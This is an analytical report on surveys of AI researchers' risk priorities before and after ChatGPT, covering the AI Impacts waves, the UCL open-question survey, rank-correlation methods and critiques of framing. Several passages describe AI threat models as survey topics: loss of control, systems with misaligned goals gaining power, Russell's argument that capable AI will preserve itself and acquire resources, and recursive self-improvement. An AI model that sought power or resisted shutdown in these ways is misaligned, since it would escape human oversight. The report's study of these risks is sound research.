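# How AI Risk Priorities Changed in Machine Learning, Fairness Research and Economics after ChatGPT

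## What the three fields worried about before ChatGPT, and how a change can be measured

Researchers in machine learning, fairness and economics study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but mostly different ones. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, especially NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Fairness researchers come from computer science, law and the social sciences, and study how automated systems treat different groups of people. Their leading conference is FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Economists study how AI affects employment, wages and productivity, and they circulate results as working papers, often years before a journal publishes them.

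On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, complied with harmful requests or showed bias. Its underlying model had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had already deployed earlier language models such as GPT-3. But ChatGPT gave anyone with a web browser access to general-purpose AI, meaning a model that people can put to many uses its developer never specified.

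ChatGPT's release date is a convenient but blurry dividing line. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a report on surveys by the research group AI Impacts, lists other events from the following year: two widely signed letters on AI safety, a shift in public awareness, and governments around the world starting to address regulation. A researcher who grew more worried during 2023 may have been reacting to any of these.

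### What each field put first

A field's risk priorities are how its members rank AI risks against one another. Machine learning researchers who worked on risk before ChatGPT mostly studied systems that break. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations, and found eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in all, that dealt substantially with safety. Robustness, the study of systems that work in general but fail in certain circumstances, accounted for 6,154 papers. Most of those dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Another 5,004 papers were in clusters on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The remaining 4,000 or so were in clusters on reward learning, in which a system learns its objective instead of being given one. Reward learning is the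 closest of these topics to the worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their designers did not intend. Fear of an AI catastrophe was a minority position, but not a rare one. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of them thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

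Fairness researchers concentrated on software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets bail, a job or a loan. They worried chiefly about allocative harm, the unfair distribution of something of value. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, coded the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, allowing several topics per paper. Fairness appeared in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. The leading subtopic under long-term impact was trust and disinformation, whereas a machine learning researcher worried about catastrophe would have meant something quite different by the phrase. The choice of datasets also reflected the focus on decisions. Among the 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset, the most used were Adult Income, COMPAS (criminal defendants and their risk scores) and German Credit.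 When Laufer and colleagues asked people affiliated with the conference where its work had made the most difference, criminal justice and hiring scored highest. Some scholars were already writing about stereotypes in language models, but decision systems remained the field's main focus.

Economists worried mainly that machines would replace people in routine work, and rarely about accidents or rogue systems. In their standard account, each job is a set of tasks. Computers and industrial machines replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or assembly, and raise the value of work that calls for judgment or personal contact. On this account, the most exposed workers were clerks and factory workers in the middle of the wage scale, and the harms were lost earnings and wider inequality. Some forecasts in the 2010s extended the threat to drivers and service workers.

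### Four kinds of evidence

A field's priorities can look quite different depending on how one measures them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML. The researchers rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage issues from a list of thirteen. Preventing bias in criminal justice was among the top five, along with safe autonomous vehicles, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance. A count of the field's safety papers would instead have suggested that its main concern was adversarial examples. There are four kinds of evidence about priorities: ratings, unprompted answers, research output and public statements. Each is affected by what researchers believe, but also by other factors.

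Ratings come from questionnaires in which respondents judge how probable or how worrying a named risk is. They are useful because a later survey can repeat the question word for word, but they are subject to framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by the wording rather than by differences in belief. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity) differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded.

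A small change in wording between two surveys can therefore look like a change in opinion. In 2016, 47% of machine learning researchers said that AI safety deserved more priority than it was getting; in the 2019 survey, 68% did. But the 2016 questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed primarily at minimizing the risks of AI, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway, while the 2019 version defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. The later definition sounds much like ordinary engineering and is easier to support. Zhang and colleagues caution that the difference in definitions may have caused the rise.

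Ratings of concern are also ambiguous. A respondent may call a risk "extremely" concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues concede that their data cannot separate the two. A higher rating for disinformation than for human extinction is therefore weak evidence that respondents think disinformation would do more harm.

Unprompted answers measure salience, which is how readily a risk comes to mind when nobody supplies a list. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned the same researchers with and without a list for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. When the researchers could tick items on a list of possible harms, they chose disinformation most often. When they had to write down the one thing that worried them most, malicious use came first. Neither ranking is more correct than the other, and asking for a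 single worry leaves out any others a person has. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and job losses a 60% chance may well write "jobs", in which case the answer doesn't record their concern about catastrophe.

Research output, meaning what a field's members publish, has the advantage that it wasn't produced in answer to a survey. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes an annotation of 100 of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, more than 3,500 sentences in all, which recorded the values each paper promoted and how far it discussed possible negative impacts. The reasoning was that heavily cited papers both reflect and shape what a discipline values. That seems reasonable, but papers are a less reliable guide to what researchers worry about, because the choice of topic also depends on what they have data and funding for and what they expect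 reviewers to accept. Michael and colleagues give the case of a young researcher who avoids a topic they think important because they believe the community does not value it.

Publications also lag behind changes in priorities, since a conference paper reflects a decision its writers made many months earlier. Trends that began before ChatGPT may also have continued after it. Laufer and colleagues found that papers on accountability became more prominent at FAccT every year from 2018 to 2021, and that work from law, social science and ethics was growing too. Further growth in 2023 would not by itself show that ChatGPT had an effect.

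Public statements, such as open letters, testimony and essays, come from people who have chosen to speak and have an audience in mind. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academic readers. Hendrycks later wrote, in a joint post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that many of these readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper therefore understated the concern behind it. Once a subject becomes respectable, people may say in 2023 what they already thought in 2021, and an observer who has only their statements will mistake an old concern for a new one.

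The four measures can change independently. For example, a researcher who has for years put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% might sign a letter in 2023 along with her colleagues, but keep writing papers about adversarial examples because that is what her grant funds. Asked in a survey what worries her most, she might answer "deepfakes", having seen one that morning. Her signature and survey answer would then suggest new concerns, although her research topic and probability estimate had not changed.

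Within a single questionnaire, one answer can also change while another stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming human workers at every task moved thirteen years earlier, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

### Changed minds or changed members

Most surveys that allow any comparison over time are repeated cross-sections, which put the same questions to a new sample each time. If the average moves, either people have changed their minds or different people are answering. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 rank loss of control first among AI risks (loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it). Over three years, 500 newcomers join, and 250 of them rank it first. The share rises from 20%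 (200 of 1,000) to 30% (450 of 1,500), even though nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers who hold the old average view can also hide a real shift among the veterans.

The two can be separated, at least roughly, in one real case. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasts from the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with those from 2016. The date by which the field as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level or high-level machine intelligence barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. But the 2019 team also went back to the people who answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them individually. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift is not statistically significant and is only weak evidence.

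The wording also differed. The recontacted group had to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as in 2016. The new sample had to imagine machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The second bar looks lower, so the new sample might have been expected to give an earlier date, and an unchanged average across the two surveys could hide some growing caution. The case does show that a steady average is weak evidence that individual respondents kept the same views.

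The AI Impacts surveys have a version of this problem on a larger scale. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 2023 survey added four more venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with the full sample and found very similar opinions. This comparison addresses the effect of adding venues, but not turnover within NeurIPS and ICML, whose authors change from year to year.

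Willingness to answer is another source of drift. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people connected with FAccT and 60 replied, a response rate of 6.5%. With so few replies, a second round could produce a different picture simply because different kinds of people chose to respond.

### Convergence, divergence and expansion

If these difficulties were resolved, we could reliably rank the same risks in two fields at two dates and look for three kinds of change. The fields have converged if their rankings have become more alike, and diverged if they have become less alike. Their rankings have expanded if they have gained new risks while the old ones have kept their order.

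Spearman's rank correlation gives the first two a number. For each risk, take the difference *d* between the ranks it holds in the two fields, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* risks and no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Expansion has to be checked separately within each field, by seeing whether the list of risks has grown longer while the old risks have stayed in the same order.

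The ranks below are invented. Field A resembles machine learning, and field B is a field that cares more about people's treatment and livelihoods.

| Risk | A before | B before | A after | B after | A, six risks | B, six risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased decisions | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
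| Job loss | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | – | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |

In the earlier rankings, four of the five risks sit three places apart, so Σd² = 9 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 9 = 36, and ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. The two rankings are close to opposite. Afterwards, researchers in both fields have moved disinformation to the top and kept the other risks in their old order. Those four risks are now two places apart, so Σd² = 16, and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The rise in ρ shows a large convergence, although researchers in the two fields still rank the other four risks differently. A fall from 0.2 to −0.8 would show divergence.

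Suppose both fields add a sixth risk, emotional dependence on chatbots, and rank it fourth. The coefficient falls from 0.2 to about −0.03, even though both lists gained the same item in the same place. Researchers in field A rank the new risk below system failure and loss of control but above biased decisions and job loss, while those in field B do the opposite. Each of these four older risks is now three places apart in the two rankings instead of two, so Σd² rises from 16 to 36, and with n = 6 the coefficient is 1 − 216/210. If both fields had ranked the new risk last, Σd² would have stayed at 16 and ρ would have risen to 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. The original five risks keep their order in both cases, and a coefficient for those five alone is still 0.2. Comparisons over time should therefore use the risks that appear on both dates and treat additions as a separate finding.

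The coefficient is also unstable when lists are short. With five risks, swapping two neighbors in one field's ranking can shift it by 0.1 to 0.4. Ranks also hide how close the underlying scores are, because even a small gap can count as a full place. In the 2019 ratings by machine learning researchers, almost every issue averaged around 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Hiring bias and technological unemployment, the items closest to the other two fields' concerns, scored only about 0.3 lower.

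Nobody can do this calculation for the real fields, because no survey known as of December 2026 has ranked the same list of risks in all three both before and after 2022. The thirteen issues in the 2019 survey might have made a decent starting point, since they ranged from biased hiring to value alignment to unemployment, but the comparison group was the American public. AI Impacts added questions about a range of possible harms only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

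*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a common list. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They gave the highest expected severity to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information. The survey has no earlier wave for comparison and reports the experts' answers only in aggregate. Saeri and colleagues note that few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another; most had asked how dangerous AI was as a whole. Testing whether the three fields have converged since ChatGPT therefore requires matching up separate records and deciding, for instance, whether an economist's "inequality" and a fairness scholar's "allocative harm" count as the same risk.

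## Surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, four months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey opened on 5 October, ten months after it. Most of the questions were identical, so these two surveys are the best available evidence on whether machine learning researchers came to see AI as more dangerous. Grace and colleagues posted the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers' median answer had already been 5% in 2016 and 2022.

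### Who took part and what they saw

For the 2022 survey, the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey project was using the other half's addresses. Of those contacted, 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 the team invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team first tested payment by offering it to 1,003 researchers and not to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50.

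AI Impacts put most questions to a random fraction of the respondents, partly to keep the survey short and partly to measure framing effects. For example, half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, while the other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Each person saw one of three wordings of the question about human extinction. A question therefore often has far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, responds to critics who thought the gap meant that many respondents had skipped questions.

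### Earlier dates for machines that outperform people

The survey's main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead got a question about full automation of labor, which has the same definition with "occupation" in place of "task". Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

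The table gives these dates and the main answers about risk. A dash means the researchers did not ask the question that year or did not report the figure.

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
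| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of catastrophe through inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. The date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later in the first period and 48 years earlier in the second. Grace and colleagues tested both of the later changes among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using a method that discounts the most extreme answers. The expected wait had shortened by about 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by about 38 years for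 full automation (a wide interval, from 13 to 62).

The forecast dates are much less trustworthy than the changes in them between surveys. Respondents put full automation about 70 years after HLMI, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2023, people who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Framing effects this large make it hard to say what date researchers actually expect. They do not explain the shift from 2022 to 2023, because the team used the same two framings in both years, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

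Researchers also changed their forecasts for specific achievements, though by less. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Among four occupations, the expected wait until machines could do the whole job fell most for AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation, by about 22 years. It fell by six years for surgeons, between three and four for retail salespeople and essentially none for truck drivers.

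AI systems that can do AI research could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors and each generation speeds up the next. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that such a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in both 2022 and 2023, even though researchers had come to expect the automation of their own work much sooner.

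### No rise in the probability of catastrophe

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for its long-run effect, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three waves. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Although estimates of that size were common among AI authors in 2023, they still make news, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

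The share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed at 5% because people answer in round numbers. In 2022, the median would have been 10% if another 3% of respondents had given 10% or more. In 2023, many more such answers would have been needed.

Whether this drop could be luck is easy to check. In 2022, 559 people answered the question, and in 2023, 2,704 did. If *p* is the share giving at least 10% and *n* the number of answers, the standard error of the difference between the two years is

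√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 10 points, so z = 10/2.3 ≈ 4.3. If opinion had been the same in both years, random sampling would produce a gap this large fewer than two times in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points.

Besides sampling error, the change in venues could also explain the drop from 48% to 38%. The 2023 wave covered more venues, and researchers who publish at AAAI or IJCAI might worry less than those at NeurIPS and ICML. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original conferences. If 48% of this group still gave at least 10%, only about 24% of the newly included researchers could have done so for the total to fall to 38%. That would be a large difference between researchers in such closely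 related areas. Grace and colleagues also found that the two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year. This comparison makes the venue explanation unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, because it covers dates and not risk answers.

A change in who finished the survey is a harder explanation to dismiss. In 2022, 179 of the 738 respondents didn't answer the question about HLMI's long-run effect, compared with only 74 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who dropped out in 2022 were mostly unworried, that year's figure of 48% was too high. Dropout could explain the entire fall only if no more than about 12 of the 179 would have given 10% or more, which is hard to believe. But if a quarter of them would have done so, the 2022 figure would have been about 42%, and more than half of the fall would disappear. Grace's reply to worries about dropout relies on the 2023 survey, which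 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

The questionnaire also changed slightly. In 2023, a randomly chosen half of the respondents rated a list of AI dangers, such as disinformation and inequality, before judging HLMI's long-run effect. The 2022 survey had no such list. Rating these dangers first may have led respondents to put more weight on outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. AI Impacts has published the anonymized data, so anyone could test this idea by comparing the two halves.

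The mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell, so respondents moved away from both extremes rather than simply becoming more optimistic. Because they were asked to assume HLMI, an earlier expected arrival date could leave their answers unchanged. A researcher who gave a 5% chance of disaster from HLMI in 2060 and now gives the same 5% for HLMI in 2047 expects the danger thirteen years sooner but is no more pessimistic about the technology. A question about catastrophe within a fixed period would have captured this change, but AI Impacts did not add one until 2023, when it asked about the next 100 years.

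### The question about control

In one of its three questions on extinction, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. A more general question, about "future AI advances" causing the same outcome, had a median of 5% in both years.

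These two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. The 2023 means have the same problem, at 19.4% for the control wording and 16.2% for the general one. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. The 10% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely researchers think loss of control is, but it can still be used to measure change between surveys because the wording stayed the same.

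The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is not very sensitive, since only 162 people answered the control question in 2022, against 661 in 2023. With samples of this size, the share of researchers answering above a given threshold could have changed by about eight percentage points without the change being distinguishable from chance. The comparison would have shown a large rise in concern about control but might have missed a small one.

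### Safety research and Russell's problem

Researchers became more favorable to safety research, but mostly before ChatGPT. AI Impacts kept its 2016 definition of safety research and asked how much society should prioritize it, compared with how much it did at the time. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016 (47% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues), 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is about four times its standard error, even though only 167 people answered in 2016. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be due to chance. In 2023 the team gave half of the respondents an extra example of safety research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, to see whether a broader description of the field would draw more support, but it made no detectable difference.

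Answers about the alignment problem changed at about the same time. AI Impacts presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system's objective may not match human values, because those values are very hard to define. Russell also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it succeed at whatever task it has, and that a system that optimizes for some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

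In 2023, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or one of the most important in the field, while 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. AI Impacts also asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI, and 31% said more valuable, 39% as valuable and 30% less valuable. This question comes closest to measuring a risk priority because it asks respondents to compare the value of working on different problems. Most respondents took Russell's problem seriously, but most did not put it ahead of other problems in AI. The pattern was the same in 2022, and respondents in both years rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had.

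Despite support for safety research, most respondents in both 2022 (59%) and 2023 (55%) said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Eleven scenarios

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality.

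Loss of control ranks low among the eleven scenarios in Grace and colleagues' chart, which runs from most to least extreme concern. A powerful system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranks seventh, and systems with the wrong goals that become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in making decisions rank tenth. Biased systems that make unjust situations worse, the traditional subject of fairness research, rank sixth. Near-total automation that leaves most people economically powerless, an extreme version of what economists study, ranks ninth, with 47% of respondents substantially or extremely concerned.

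The thirty-year window probably reduced concern about the scenarios involving misaligned goals, because respondents saw only a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years, whereas deepfakes already existed. AI Impacts also asked respondents about eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The only trait with a median rating below an even chance was "take actions to attain power", which is a step in the usual argument for catastrophe.

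AI Impacts first asked researchers about the list of scenarios in 2023, so its results can't show whether disinformation already ranked first before ChatGPT's release. Disinformation was also the most common choice on the list that O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers in 2024, but that survey also came after the release.

### Other early readings

Surveys by other teams give some idea of opinion before ChatGPT, although none used quite the same questions. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. The median for a very bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The 2019 team set a lower bar for machine intelligence, which made the prospect less drastic, and this explains the lower 2019 median more simply than a temporary change in opinion would.

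Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers at about the same time as the 2022 AI Impacts wave, and 36% of respondents found an AI catastrophe plausible. In the AI Impacts sample, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that language researchers were less worried, because "plausible" has no fixed probability and the 327 who responded were only about 5% of the people the survey was meant to represent. In a forecasting study, also in 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

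Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The AI Impacts survey from the same year had a similar result, with 68% of respondents thinking good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Even so, 48% of this optimistic group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

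### Framing and participation

Critics of the surveys mostly object to how they measure fear of catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

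The complaint about the HLMI assumption is partly right. A researcher who gives HLMI an even chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, puts the overall risk at 5% but will answer 10%. The three extinction questions do not contain this assumption, however, and their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. In reply to the broader charge, Grace says that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Van Erven's point is also partly right. The control question suggests that answers depend on whether a mechanism is mentioned, and Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that it isn't clear what sort of disaster respondents have in mind. The wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote in other dangers.

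Grace also argues against the suspicion that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would presumably enter 0 or 1. This is reasonable, but it does not show that people who answered 5% would still do so after seeing the odds of other rare events. Seeing such odds changed people's answers in the experiment by Karger and colleagues.

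The other dispute is about who responds. Several funders of AI Impacts have ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major existential threat, and researchers who share that concern may be more willing to take part. Grace accepts that they probably are. However, the invitation did not mention risk, and only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence that this did not skew the estimates is that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave extinction or severe disempowerment a median probability of 5%, the same as everyone else.

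It is less clear how much the more engaged respondents differ, because two tables in the appendix to the paper by Grace and colleagues are inconsistent. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the other, the median for the group that had thought more was 5%. If both tables describe the same people, at least one is wrong, because the first implies a median above 10%.

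Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations and junior people answer them. Grace and colleagues did find that researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But their opinions were hardly different, with 59% of them putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so their lower response rate would make the sample look less worried than the field.

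These objections cast more doubt on the 5% figure than on the comparison over time. If the questions push people toward worry, they did so in both years, and a bias can distort the trend only if it changed between waves, as the dropout rate did. Mitchell's other objection matters more for comparing fields. AI Impacts did not invite authors from FAccT or from AIES, another conference on AI ethics, so its surveys don't show what fairness researchers thought before or after ChatGPT.

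### After 2023

Results from the 2024 wave would show whether the fall in the risk estimates lasted, but none are known as of December 2026. They were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts posted Grace's FAQ on 31 October 2025.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The closest question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Support for slowing down may well have grown in the three years between, but the questions also differed. AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option, and a researcher can be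 hopeful about fast progress in general while wanting the most powerful systems held back.

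## What AI researchers name when asked an open question

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked thousands of AI researchers to write down what worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In a fuller analysis from March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks.

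### Who answered, and how the team sorted the answers

No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI, machine learning, computer vision or language categories, and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random, without offering payment. Between 20 June and 22 July, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 of them, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organizations. The sample is broader than the AI Impacts sample because it includes scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it.

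The two teams count response rates differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives the UCL rate as 4%, which matches the number of people analyzed. She compares it with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which counts everyone who gave any answer. A more equal comparison is that about 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted reached the last question, while 5.3% of those UCL contacted finished. The UCL survey is therefore more exposed to self-selection, as O'Donovan and colleagues accept, although nobody knows which way this would push the answers.

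The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers. Software that groups texts by topic proved unhelpful, so one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. The team revised these to 51 and sorted all the answers by hand, putting each into at most three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the primary coder and concedes that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The 2026 paper does not report whether a second person working independently would have sorted the answers the same way.

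The table shows the sixteen most common worries.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality; "black box" models | 3.8% each |
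| Existential risk | 3.4% |

AI researchers named both jobs and bias more often than alignment and control. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% compared with 4%). Researchers at companies named jobs slightly more often than those at universities (9% compared with 7%), but according to Karanam the two groups named existential risk about equally often.

The exact order is less reliable than the percentages suggest, because misuse and malicious use can be hard to distinguish. The paper defines malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example of misuse is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which another coder might have classified as malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents who worried about misuse said what kind they had in mind.

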